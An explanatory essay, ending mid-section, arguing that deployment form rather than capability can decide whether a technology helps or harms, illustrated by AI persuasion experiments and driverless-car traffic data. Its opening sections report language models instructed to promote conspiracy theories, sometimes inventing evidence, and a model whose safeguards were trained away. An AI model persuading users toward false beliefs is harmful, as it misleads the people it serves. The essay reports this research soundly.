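# Deployment form versus capability in whether an AI technology helps or harms

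## What deployment form means and how its effect can be tested

Researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief in the theories rose by an average of 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for them and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against them.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on 814 adults in the United States. Both groups talked to the same model through the same kind of chat window, and only the model's instructions differed. Each shift was about one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. The shifts were that large partly because everyone began unsure, so their starting answers lay close together. The result is a small example of a general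 claim that, at a given level of capability, a change of deployment form can turn an AI system that helps people into one that harms them. Much of the debate about AI risk is about how powerful a system is and how its makers trained it. If the claim is right, it also matters a good deal who owns the system, what part people play in using it, what its operators want it to maximise, who pays for it and who may use it.

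### Capability and the five parts of form

Capability means what a system can do, regardless of who runs it or why. GPT-4o, for example, can make about a dozen checkable factual claims in a short conversation, whichever side of an argument a deployer assigns it. Deployment form means the combination of ownership, interface, objective, revenue source and access terms under which people use a system.

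Ownership determines who controls the system and bears its costs, whether a household, a company with a fleet, a hospital or a state. The interface is what users see and do, including how much of the task they still do themselves. The objective is what the operator sets the system to pursue. In a recommender system, this is the quantity the ranking maximises, and in a chatbot it is set mostly by the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a language model before the user types anything. Revenue source means who pays and for what, such as a fare, a subscription, an advertiser's fee or a public budget. It is distinct from the objective, because a company that lives on advertising can rank posts by something other than advertising income, at least for a while. Access terms set who may use the system, on what conditions and with which safeguards.

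In the conspiracy experiment, the researchers kept four of these constant and changed only the objective. The model belonged to OpenAI, the interface was a text conversation, nobody was selling anything, and only recruited participants could take part.

In a follow-up with 818 people, Costello and colleagues kept GPT-4o and added a line to its system prompt requiring accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief among people who heard the case for the conspiracy shrank by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the case against it still lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before. They describe this as a model-level intervention, but under the definitions used here it is a change of form, because the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, did not change. They also tested a change to the model itself, using a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed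 by further training. This version raised belief by 13.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the standard version's 11.9. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of form relative to the model, because the standard model already went along with the request to promote a conspiracy in 97% of conversations, so there was hardly any safeguard left to remove.

A model also has dispositions, acquired in training, which are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Like capability, they are properties of the model, but they differ from capability because a model that declines to write propaganda may still be able to write it.

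### Two invented tables

Suppose somebody could measure a system's net effect on people as a single number, positive for benefit and negative for harm, for a weak and a strong version of the system, each deployed in form A and form B. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example: form sets the sign | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | +1 | −1 |
| High capability | +5 | −5 |

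Here capability determines the size of the effect, and form determines whether it is positive or negative. Anyone who pooled the two forms would get an average of zero in both rows and might conclude that capability makes no difference, even though it makes each effect five times as large. The gap between the forms also grows from 2 units to 10, so the choice of form matters more as systems improve.

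The next figures are also invented.

| Invented example: capability sets the sign | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | +1 | 0 |
| High capability | −5 | −6 |

Form still has an effect, since B is one unit worse than A in either row. But the strong system is harmful in both forms and the weak one in neither, so capability determines whether the technology helps or harms. A pattern like this would refute the claim. It would also change what people should do about AI. Redesigning the product would recover one unit out of six, so people who wanted to avoid the harm would have to hold back the capability or alter the model.

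The claim is only that form *can* reverse the sign of the effect, so one real reversal is enough to make it true in some case, and the pair of results at the top is one. Determining which table the evidence in a given field resembles is harder and requires varying the model as well as the form.

Costello and colleagues did this in their last experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models whose prompts all allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote the conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 was given the same instruction but lowered belief by 14.0 points. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of those conversations and refused in another 15.6%. The instruction determined whether belief rose or fell with three of the models, but with GPT-5.2 the model itself did.

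The protective effect here came from GPT-5.2's disposition. Nothing suggests that the model was unable to make a case for chemtrails, so the result does not quite fit the pattern in the table where capability determines whether the technology helps or harms. The result does limit the claim, because an operator's objective can reverse an effect only if the model goes along with it. Even without this limit, the claim is more modest than the argument of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model at all.

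### How closely a comparison matches

A matched comparison compares two deployments whose underlying technology is as similar as possible. How similar the technology is varies widely between comparisons, and the strength of the evidence depends on it.

The best test compares the same model in two forms and randomly assigns people to one or the other. The conspiracy experiment does this, as does a school trial that gave some students a plain GPT-4 chatbot (GPT Base) and others the same model with tutoring instructions (GPT Tutor). Random assignment matters because people who choose a tutoring app probably differ from people who choose a general chatbot, and those differences could produce the whole result. Comparisons outside an experiment are also less reliable because a company may update the model behind one product but not the other.

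Even a perfectly run trial of this kind has a weakness, because form can change how well the model works. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models the same permitted actions through two interfaces. One, the Model Context Protocol, lists the actions as named tools with structured fields. The other is a command line, where the model types commands as text. The same software checked and carried out every action, and the starting state, settings and step budget did not change. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 through the command line and 20.1 through the named tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did better through the tools, scoring 64.4 compared with 59.5 through the command line. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, the two interfaces led to a different action, failure or result at some step.

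No people took part in those tasks, and most of the models were small, so the numbers do not carry over directly to products, but the warning still applies. If students learn more from one chatbot than from another built on the same model, the better one might give them more to do, or the model might make fewer mistakes in that interface. A careful trial would measure the model's accuracy under both forms separately from the effect on users. A score taken through one interface is also only a lower bound on capability. Qwen3-14B could evidently do many of the household tasks it failed through the tools, since it did them by typing commands.

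An instruction can have a similar side effect. When Costello and colleagues required GPT-4o to be truthful, it failed to argue for the conspiracy in 14.8% of the conversations where it was assigned to, and belief dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the conspiracy, truthfully, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. The two-thirds cut therefore reflects both the conversations in which the model changed sides and the weaker material it had in the rest. The 64% is the relevant figure for whether true statements persuade less than false ones.

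A weaker test compares two products that use the same technique. For example, two video services might both predict what a viewer will watch next from the viewing histories of similar people, but one ranks videos by expected minutes watched and the other by ratings. Even with the same general technique, the services will differ in their catalogues, the amount of data they have and the accuracy of their predictions. Their audiences will differ too, and because companies choose a form to suit their audience, it is hard to separate the effect of the form from the effect of the users. The evidence is much stronger when a single product changes form on a known date and keeps its technique, especially if a similar product that did not change is available for comparison.

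The weakest grade of evidence comes from comparing the same broad technology in two industries, such as machine vision in hospitals and in policing. Nearly everything differs between them, including the task, the law and what counts as a good outcome. The comparison can therefore suggest a mechanism worth testing, but it cannot show that the mechanism caused the difference in outcomes.

### Winner, Kranzberg and Barley

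The idea appears in earlier writing about technology. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes two ways a technical object can have political effects. In the first, a design detail determines who gains and who loses. Winner's example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses and, with them, poor and Black passengers. (Later scholars have disputed the story.) Taller bridges would have been the same technology with a different effect. In the second, the technology itself requires a particular arrangement of power, or at least fits badly with any other. Winner considered the atomic bomb the clearest case, because a state that owns one needs a strict chain of command to guard it. Either of the invented tables could therefore be consistent with the essay, depending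 on the technology.

Six years later, in *Technology and History*, the historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986) gave the best-known statement of the idea: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant, among other things, that one technology can have very different results in different circumstances. His main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries, which could afford substitutes, banned it once they saw the damage it did to birds and fish. India kept using it, and according to World Health Organization figures Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria there from 100 million cases a year to 15,000 and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500.

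Those figures compare India before and after DDT, so they include the effects of everything else that changed in Indian public health over two decades. The case is also an odd matched comparison, because the two places used the same chemical but differed in almost everything else. India had far more malaria and far less money. There is also no reason to think that DDT spared Indian wildlife. It did harm in both places, but in India a very large benefit outweighed the harm, so only the net effect changed from harmful to helpful. The same will be true of many AI systems, and anyone who reports that a new deployment form turned harm into help should state which harms and benefits they counted.

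In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Schatzberg remarks that Kranzberg's own discussion hardly makes his law clear. The unclear part is "nor is it neutral," which could stand for either of two rival theories. It could mean that context always makes the result good or bad, or that the technology itself partly determines the result.

For a 1986 paper, the sociologist Stephen Barley observed doctors and technologists at two Massachusetts hospitals, called Suburban and Urban in the study, before they introduced CT scanners and for nearly nine months afterwards. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell the study in detail in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*. At Suburban, a radiologist and technologists who all knew CT were solving problems together by the third week. Then five radiologists without CT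 experience began to rotate through. The technologists quietly taught them, but the doctors grew embarrassed and hostile, and eventually retreated to their office and left most scanning decisions to the technologists. At Urban, the radiologists gave orders without reasons and often took over the controls, and the technologists kept asking what to do next. Inexperienced doctors arrived there later too, but they asked the technologists for help and stayed in the room. Doctors at Urban kept more of their authority than those at Suburban through all 37 weeks that Barley observed.

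The hospitals used the same technology but divided the work differently. They also differed in their technologists' experience. Suburban had hired two technologists with CT experience and transferred two without it, whereas Urban had staffed its unit with eight people from other kinds of imaging. Black and colleagues built a simulation around this difference, in which a scanner's benefits tend to arrive fastest when doctors and technologists have a balance of expertise. Prior knowledge is therefore a plausible cause of what Barley saw, and it is more a fact about the staff than about the form of deployment.

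Barley's statistical analysis is also disputed. Barley fitted straight lines to the share of operational decisions that doctors made over time. *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) re-analysed the data with a transformation often used for proportions, a curve instead of straight lines, and fewer separate phases. Under those assumptions, the two departments did not differ in their rate of decentralisation or in the number of phases. The re-analysis does not affect Barley's descriptions of daily behaviour, but the measured contrast between the hospitals evidently depends on the statistical assumptions. Barley also measured who made decisions, which is neither a benefit nor a harm in itself. The study is therefore evidence on whether the setting changes a technology's effect at all, but not on whether it can turn a benefit into a harm.

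### Technological determinism

The opposing tradition is technological determinism, which Kranzberg defines as the doctrine that technology is the main factor shaping how people live, what they value and what institutions they have. The historian Lynn White had answered that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter." Kranzberg objected that an open door is an invitation, that somebody decided which doors to open, and that anyone who enters has to follow the corridor on the other side and may be unable to turn back. He admitted that historians did not know whether determinism was true.

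*Dilemmas of Determinism* says that philosophers of technology were once among the keenest defenders of technological determinism and historians its fiercest critics, partly because they worked at different scales. In Barley's hospitals, a great deal of what happened inside the scanning room depended on who had trained where and who lost their temper, but at a larger scale both hospitals bought the scanner, as hospitals in rich countries generally did.

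Determinists also point to competition as a mechanism. If one way of using a technology makes a company richer or an army stronger, rivals copy it or fall behind, and eventually that way is the only one left, whatever anyone would have preferred. The start-up Mechanize, which works towards automating the whole economy, applied this reasoning to AI in its essay "The future of AI is already written". The essay treats the choice between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that assist workers as only apparent, because full automation will come either way. Luke Drago (2025), co-founder of another start-up, rejects such total determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can still steer which technologies develop ahead of others.

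Matched comparisons cannot settle that dispute by themselves. A determinist can accept that GPT-4o raises belief under one instruction and lowers it under another, along with every similar result, and still maintain that market forces will determine which instruction is used. On this view, the form of deployment determines whether the technology helps or harms, but nobody gets to choose the form for long. Answering this view requires evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a form of deployment that lasted even though a rival form was more profitable, or a law that changed the form for every competitor at once.

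## Self-driving cars owned by households and by fleets

A household can own a driverless car, or a company can own thousands and sell rides. The sensors and software could be identical, so comparing the two arrangements is a fairly clean test of whether ownership can turn a helpful technology into a harmful one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already runs driverless rides in ten large American metropolitan areas and plans to enter more than 20 other cities, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026).

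The harm at issue is traffic, which transport researchers usually measure in vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance vehicles drive with or without anyone inside. Extra VMT tends to bring congestion, and even electric cars shed particles from their brakes and tyres. Several other effects of driverless cars depend much less on who owns them. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, notes that the possible gains in safety, free time for passengers and rides for people who cannot drive apply to many kinds of automated vehicle, so they are less relevant to the choice between a robotaxi and a private self-driving car.

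### Where the extra miles come from

Driving takes attention as well as time. In a driverless car, travellers can read, work or sleep, so they give up less for each hour on the road, and they travel more. They take trips they would have skipped, go to shops further away, stop taking the train, and in the long run may move further from work. Economists call this additional travel induced demand, and it can happen whether a household or a fleet owns the car.

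Ownership affects the price of one more trip. A household that owns the car has already paid for it, so another trip costs only electricity and wear. A robotaxi rider pays a fare each time, and in the long run fares have to cover the cars, depots and staff. An owner therefore has less reason to limit trips. Fares discourage trips less when a company sets them below cost to win customers.

Each kind of owner also has its own reasons to send a car out empty. A private car can run errands, or go home to avoid a parking charge. Suppose a commuter lives 10 miles from an office where parking costs $20 a day, and the car costs 30 cents a mile to run (all invented figures). If the car parks at the office, it drives 20 miles a day. If it goes home after the morning drop-off and returns in the evening, it drives 40, half of them empty. The extra 20 miles cost $6, so the owner saves $14 a day by doubling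 the car's mileage.

A fleet car has to drive from one passenger to the next, and while it waits for a request it may move towards a district where the company expects more requests. It also has to recharge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* reports that Waymo has relied mainly on a single depot in the south-east of its San Francisco service area, so a car that runs low on charge in the Sunset District has to drive much further than one in Bernal Heights, which is near the depot.

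A fleet can, however, save miles by pooling, which means putting strangers who are going the same way into one vehicle. Private cars rarely do this. Pooling differs from ordinary robotaxi use, where many people share the car over a day but each party rides alone.

### Vehicle miles per passenger-mile

All of these effects fit into one formula:

VMT = passenger-miles / (passengers per loaded mile × loaded share of miles)

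A passenger-mile is one person carried one mile, and a loaded mile is one driven with at least one passenger. The formula is true by definition, so people can only dispute the numbers that go into it. Induced demand raises passenger-miles in the numerator. Empty trips to run errands, return home or reposition the car lower the loaded share in the denominator. Pooling raises the number of passengers per loaded mile.

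California requires robotaxi companies to report some of these numbers. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips, 19.3 million passengers and 86.3 million vehicle miles. Passengers were on board for 53.6% of the miles, and the average trip carried about 1.4 people. Waymo's cars therefore drove about 133 miles, or 100 / (1.4 × 0.536), for every 100 passenger-miles. A car carrying the same 1.4 people with no empty miles would have driven 71.

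To match the ordinary car's figure of 71 without reducing its empty driving, the fleet would have to carry about 2.6 people per loaded mile. Better dispatching alone would not be enough, because a fleet carrying 1.4 people would have to eliminate empty miles entirely, and any taxi has to drive to its next passenger.

The calculation uses passengers per trip, but the formula requires passengers per loaded mile. The two are equal only if party size and trip length are unrelated. For example, if six people each ride alone for 3 miles and four couples each ride 6 miles, the average is 1.4 passengers per trip but 1.57 per loaded mile, because the couples go further. If Waymo's larger parties also take longer rides, the true figure is below 133. The assumption can be tested with the passenger-miles that Our World in Data (2025) publishes for California's robotaxis, which multiply the distance by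 the actual number of people in the car.

The figure of 71 also makes the ordinary car look better than it should. The formula counts a parent who drives a teenager to practice and returns alone as a passenger on the way back, although the parent made the trip only for the teenager. If a robotaxi did the same job, the return trip would count as empty.

Automation does not seem to cause most of the empty driving. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ride-hailing cars with human drivers, such as those on Uber and Lyft, run without a paying passenger for more than 40% of their miles. At 1.4 people per ride, that would mean at least 119 vehicle miles per 100 passenger-miles. Comparing these cars with self-driving fleets keeps the form of deployment roughly constant while changing the technology, and the results look similar.

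Growth has made Waymo's fleet more efficient in some ways. Abdelhalim found that empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 between August 2023 and the end of 2025. The share of driving spent on the way to a confirmed pickup declined slowly but steadily, probably because more cars and more riders meant a car was usually closer. The share spent waiting for a request or moving into position showed no clear trend, and the share with a passenger aboard stayed between 55% and 57% from mid-2025.

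The most recent data show more empty driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars had no riders for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%, and empty miles per ride rose from roughly 2.8 to 3.9. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand over a weak summer, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, and that they may have been poorly positioned after a pause in freeway service. If preparation for new territory explains much of the increase, part of the empty driving comes from expansion and may fall again.

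| Case | Loaded share | Passengers per loaded mile | Vehicle miles per 100 passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no empty miles | 100% | 1.4 | 71 |
| Waymo, August 2023 to December 2025 | 53.6% | 1.4 | 133 |
| Waymo, second quarter of 2026 | 58.9% | 1.4 (assumed) | 121 |
| Waymo, third quarter of 2026 | 52.1% | 1.4 (assumed) | 137 |
| Pooled fleet that matches the car | 53.6% | 2.61 | 71 |

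The table holds the amount of travel constant, but whether a fleet adds to a city's traffic also depends on what its riders would have done otherwise. A robotaxi ride that replaces an Uber ride adds very little traffic, while one that replaces a bus journey adds the whole trip and the miles the car drives empty before and after it.

### Forty-three households with chauffeurs

The best evidence on household ownership comes from an experiment that used chauffeurs to stand in for driverless cars. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, researchers gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a personal chauffeur for one or two weeks. The chauffeur took over the driving and, much like a driverless car, could be sent out without a passenger. The researchers tracked each household's travel before, during and after this period.

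Household vehicle miles traveled rose by 60% on average, and more than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021), a policy brief on the same experiment, explains that households sent the car on errands, or sent it home after a drop-off to save on parking.

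Total trips rose by 25%, and the chauffeur was alone on 85% of the additional ones, so the people themselves took only about 4% more trips. Most of the other extra mileage must therefore have come from longer trips and from trips that people used to make some other way. Transit trips fell by 70%, ride-hailing by 55%, cycling by 38% and walking by 10%. Some households used the chauffeur instead of transit to get to San Francisco, about 90 miles away.

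The household cars added traffic mainly because people used them much more. They drove a smaller share of their miles empty than Waymo's cars did. If a household went from 100 miles to 160 and a little over 30 of those were empty, someone from the household was on board for about four-fifths of the miles, while Waymo's cars carried passengers for 54% of theirs.

Much of that use was valuable to the participants. Vehicle miles traveled rose by 121% in households with retirees and by 137% in those that had driven least beforehand, though large percentages are easier to reach from a low base. Older and disabled participants said they could travel at night, go further and stop planning around a bus timetable. As in Kranzberg's DDT case, counting only the harm misses what people gained.

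The 60% estimate could be too high or too low. The sample was small and came from one region. Participants knew the chauffeur would leave after a week or two, so they may have packed in visits and long trips that they would otherwise have spread over months. They also did not have to buy a driverless car first. On the other hand, some people probably hesitate to send a person across town on a trivial errand, and two weeks with a driver is too short to lead anyone to move to a distant suburb. The experiment compared household cars with and without a chauffeur and had no group that used a fleet, so it cannot by itself show how ownership affects travel.

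### Averages over simulations

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, compared the two kinds of ownership in a 2026 meta-analysis of 26 earlier studies. Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that they found vehicle miles traveled (VMT) rose by an average of 5.95% overall, by about 5.3% where the driverless cars were shared and by about 6.9% where they were not.

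Traffic rose with both private and shared cars. If the two averages were directly comparable, switching from private cars to shared ones would reduce total VMT by about 1.5%, a small reduction for a complete change of ownership. They are only roughly comparable, because each average comes from different studies, with different cities and assumptions. An average rise of 6% may understate the effect on a commuter. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) quotes Mattingly's view that increases of this size are enough to jam key intersections. It also reports a worst case from the meta-analysis in which empty driving doubles a city's daily mileage.

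William Riggs of the University of San Francisco objects to this whole approach. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) classified the studies behind the meta-analysis and found mostly simulations, built on artificial demand or on travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. Many assume that automation makes travel time less of a burden. That assumption leads a model to predict more travel, and the size of the increase depends largely on how much the modeller chose to reduce the burden. Few of the studies used real data on occupancy, prices or rider behaviour. Riggs adds that real fleets improve with experience, citing a fall in the empty share of Waymo's miles from about 63% in 2023 to about 44%.

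The criticism of the models is fair, and the difference between 5.3% and 6.9% deserves little weight. But the behavior of the Sacramento households supports the assumption that easier travel leads to more travel. The Waymo figures measure only how much of a fleet's driving is empty. That share can fall while the fleet still adds to a city's traffic, and California's public reports do not record how riders would otherwise have travelled. The trend has also weakened, as the empty share went below 44% in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose to nearly 48% in the third.

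### What pooling does in the simulations

Much of the hope that driverless fleets would clear the streets of cars comes from work on Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. Its 2015 report *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* simulated the city's daily trips with fleets of self-driving cars in place of private cars and buses. With the metro still running, a fleet in which strangers shared rides needed about a tenth as many cars as the city had, but drove about 6% further in total than the cars it replaced. A fleet that carried one party at a time drove about 44% further, and about 89% further without the metro. A 2016 follow-up, *Shared Mobility*, simulated six-seat taxis and on-demand minibuses instead, and vehicle travel at peak hours fell by 37%.

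All of these are fleets, so ownership cannot explain why some added a great deal of traffic and one reduced it. The differences came from how many people rode together, the size of the vehicles and whether there was a metro to carry the heaviest flows.

The Lisbon results predate any large driverless fleet in a city and are best read as a calculation of what is physically possible. The calculation assumes that everyone gives up their car at once and accepts rides with strangers, and that nobody travels more because travel has become easier. Waymo's riders have not behaved this way so far. Abdelhalim found that the average number of passengers per trip stayed near 1.4 over 29 months, and interprets this as a sign that people are not much inclined to share rides.

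More recent models find a smaller benefit. In a simulation of the Minneapolis–Saint Paul region by Yan and colleagues, a shared driverless fleet generated 13% more VMT. Pooling then reduced the fleet's VMT by 17% on average and its empty miles by 26%. If the 13% and 17% figures apply to the same trips, pooling would bring total VMT to about 6% below its original level, turning an increase into a decrease without a change in ownership. A modest amount of induced travel would cancel that reduction.

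Pooling can also look better in the formula than it is. A detour to collect someone else adds passenger-miles for a passenger already in the car without bringing that passenger any closer to the destination. Counting only the direct distance for each person would correct this.

On this evidence, ownership alone does not determine whether driverless cars increase or reduce traffic. They increase it when households own them, and also when fleets carry one party at a time. Ownership does affect which remedies are available, because a company can have strangers share a car if they are willing, while a household's car doesn't carry strangers.

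### Owners who rent out their cars

Household and fleet ownership may not stay separate. Tesla has said it wants customers to be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi network, so that a private car could work as a taxi while its owner is at the office. Li and Zardini (2026) built a mathematical model of this arrangement in *To Own or Not to Own?* and found that the number of owners can go up or down, so a city may not need fewer cars.

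People in the model differ in how much of the day they need a car. Each decides whether to buy one, and each owner decides how much of the car's spare time to offer for rent. Owners offer either all of it or none, because the gain from renting is proportional to the hours offered, so if one hour is worth renting out, every spare hour is. The drawback is that the car may be busy when its owner wants it back. This drawback is greater for people who travel a lot, so the heaviest users tend not to rent out their cars.

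Renting then pulls ownership in opposite directions. Some people give up their car because a rented one is usually close by. Others who hardly travel at all buy a car as an investment, to earn fares. In markets where the investors supply all the rented cars:

change in ownership = share who buy a car to rent it out − share who give up their own

Li and Zardini put American travel and cost data into the model. When trips were spread over 24 hours, renting reduced car ownership if driverless cars cost little more than ordinary ones, but raised it in dense cities if they cost a lot more. The increase occurs because renting out a car is more profitable when a high price has deterred people who want one for themselves, leaving fewer cars to rent. When all travel fell within a 12-hour window, ownership dropped in most of the rental markets that formed. With an 8-hour window, it dropped in all of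 them, and with a 4-hour window, no rental market formed because everybody needed their car at the same time.

The model counts vehicles but not vehicle miles traveled (VMT). This is a serious gap for assessing traffic, because the Lisbon fleets needed a small fraction of the cars but could still drive further in total. A private car that earns fares will drive to its pickups like any other taxi. If the fares persuade a household to buy a car it would not otherwise have bought, the household can also make easy extra trips, as the Sacramento families did.

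### Curb rules and road prices

Parking costs and restrictions affect how both fleets and private cars are used. In a 2026 study, researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University simulated a fleet of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, with and without waiting at the curb between rides. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, described the study in an interview with Hubbard (2026), in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*. When waiting was completely banned, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, about 60% more than when it was allowed. That raised the distance per trip from roughly 5.2 to 8.3 kilometres for the same passengers.

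The size of the effect depends on what an idle car does instead. The simulator sent idle cars on short, made-up trips around areas of predicted demand. An operator with well-placed car parks could avoid some of that driving. Autofleet, which supplied the simulator, reports that a narrower ban covering only residential streets and metered spaces raised empty travel by just 5.4%. The model also leaves out congestion, so it estimates how much further the cars would drive but not how much they would delay other travellers.

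Waymo has a stake in the study's result. It proposed the study and helped design the experiments, although Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and reran nothing at Waymo's request. According to Autofleet's account, Waymo provided data, but Hyland says Waymo gave only a rough idea of its fleet size and the trip and parking data came from other firms. As Hyland acknowledges, the direction of the result is hardly in doubt either way, because a car that isn't allowed to stop has to keep moving.

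Waymo has since used the study to argue for permits that would let its cars wait at the curb. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), the company argues that empty miles can never fall to zero, so cities should decide how many they will accept in return for the benefits. The transport advocate Chris Kucera replied in Streetsblog SF's *Op-Ed* (2026) that San Francisco does not ban waiting, so a total ban is an odd baseline. Kucera does not object to waiting itself but thinks the company should pay for the space.

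The simulation supports the idea that it would. The ban added about 120 kilometres (75 miles) of driving per car per day, which comes to a little over $20 at the invented running cost of 30 cents a mile. A company with no cheaper place to park would pay up to that amount per car for a day at the curb rather than keep its cars circling. A city could therefore charge a substantial price and still get most of the reduction in traffic. Free space for private cars is a subsidy too. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026) argues that cities have been giving most of their curb to private cars for almost a century, at far below its value.

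High parking prices instead encourage private driverless cars to drive empty if road use is free. The commuter with the $20 parking charge sends the car home for this reason. A charge of more than 70 cents per empty mile would make parking cheaper, since it would bring the total cost of the extra 20 miles above $20. Cities therefore have to adjust parking and road prices together, or they will move parked cars into traffic. A charge on every mile, loaded or empty, would also discourage some of the induced trips, but it would reduce the benefit to the retirees in Sacramento as well. Harb and colleagues suggest allowances for older, disabled and poorer travellers for this reason.

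Governments set road prices and curb rules, so these are not strictly part of the deployment form that a company or household chooses. They can still determine which form is worth choosing, and unlike a company's promise to drive less, they apply to its competitors too. But the government that has to deal with the traffic may not have the power to act. In California, two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, decide how many robotaxis may operate, where and at what hours, and San Francisco has no say over permits. The city does control its parking meters, and it already has a pilot scheme that varies their prices with demand.

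## Automation that assists a driver and automation that replaces one

Most cars with automation still have a human driver. Carmakers differ in how they divide the work between that driver and the car's cameras, radar and software. This division is part of the interface, and it can affect safety even when the sensors are much the same.

| Role | What the person does | What the machine does | How the combination fails |
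|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency backstop | Drives the whole time | Warns, and brakes or steers only when a crash is close | The machine misses a hazard that the driver has also missed, or brakes for no reason |
| Partial automation (SAE Level 2) | Watches the road and takes over when necessary | Steers and controls speed continuously | The machine misses a hazard while the driver is looking elsewhere |
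| Driverless operation (SAE Level 4) | Rides as a passenger | Does all the driving, under set conditions | The machine makes a mistake and nobody in the car corrects it |

With both a backstop and partial automation, a crash usually means that the machine and the driver both missed a hazard, but the driver's likelihood of missing it differs between the two. Driverless cars also fail in ways that people rarely do. *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (Kidd, 2024) mentions cars unable to handle traffic cones or stuck in construction zones, and one from the robotaxi company Cruise that dragged a pedestrian already struck by another vehicle.

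### Emergency braking

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million American vehicles from nine carmakers, which pool their data with the federal government. Crash reports don't record how far a car usually drives, so the study compares how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they are hit from behind. Emergency braking should prevent the first kind of crash but hardly affect the second, so the second can stand in for a car's exposure to traffic.

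On this measure, emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 42%. The overall reduction grew from 45.5% in model year 2015–17 cars to 51.6% in 2021–23 cars. The version that detects pedestrians reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by only 8.5%.

### What partial automation adds

Partial automation uses similar sensors but works continuously. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that it provides a further safety benefit.

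The closest comparison involved the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV sold with different packages. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states and estimates of the miles these cars drove. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation. Emergency braking worked the same way with and without ProPILOT, so much of the technology was the same in the cars being compared.

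Something about the cars or their owners other than partial automation must explain at least part of the difference between 54% and 62%. Cars with ProPILOT had the same apparent advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch it on.

Headlights may explain some of the difference in crash rates. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark. But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, while Rogues with ProPILOT and lane departure prevention left their lanes 44% less often than cars without these features. Headlights can't explain all of that reduction. People who buy the premium package may also drive differently.

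In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. Insurance claims showed no significant extra benefit in either make. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats."

The cars were five to eleven years old at the time, but the more recent PARTS data give little sign that newer systems do better. Cars with lane keeping, which steers only when the car drifts, had 5% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and cars that also had the continuous lane centering used in partial automation had 4% fewer. For fatal and serious crashes, only the group with lane centering showed a statistically significant reduction, of 12% (plausible range 1% to 21%).

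Both studies recorded which equipment a car had but not whether the driver was using it. Suppose drivers switch on partial automation for a tenth of their miles, and it doubles the crash rate on those miles (invented figures). The car's overall crash rate would rise by only 10%, which a study could easily miss. A benefit of similar size would be just as hard to detect. So there is good evidence that automation helps when it backs up a driver, but no clear evidence that having a person supervise it adds to that benefit or turns it into a harm.

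### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

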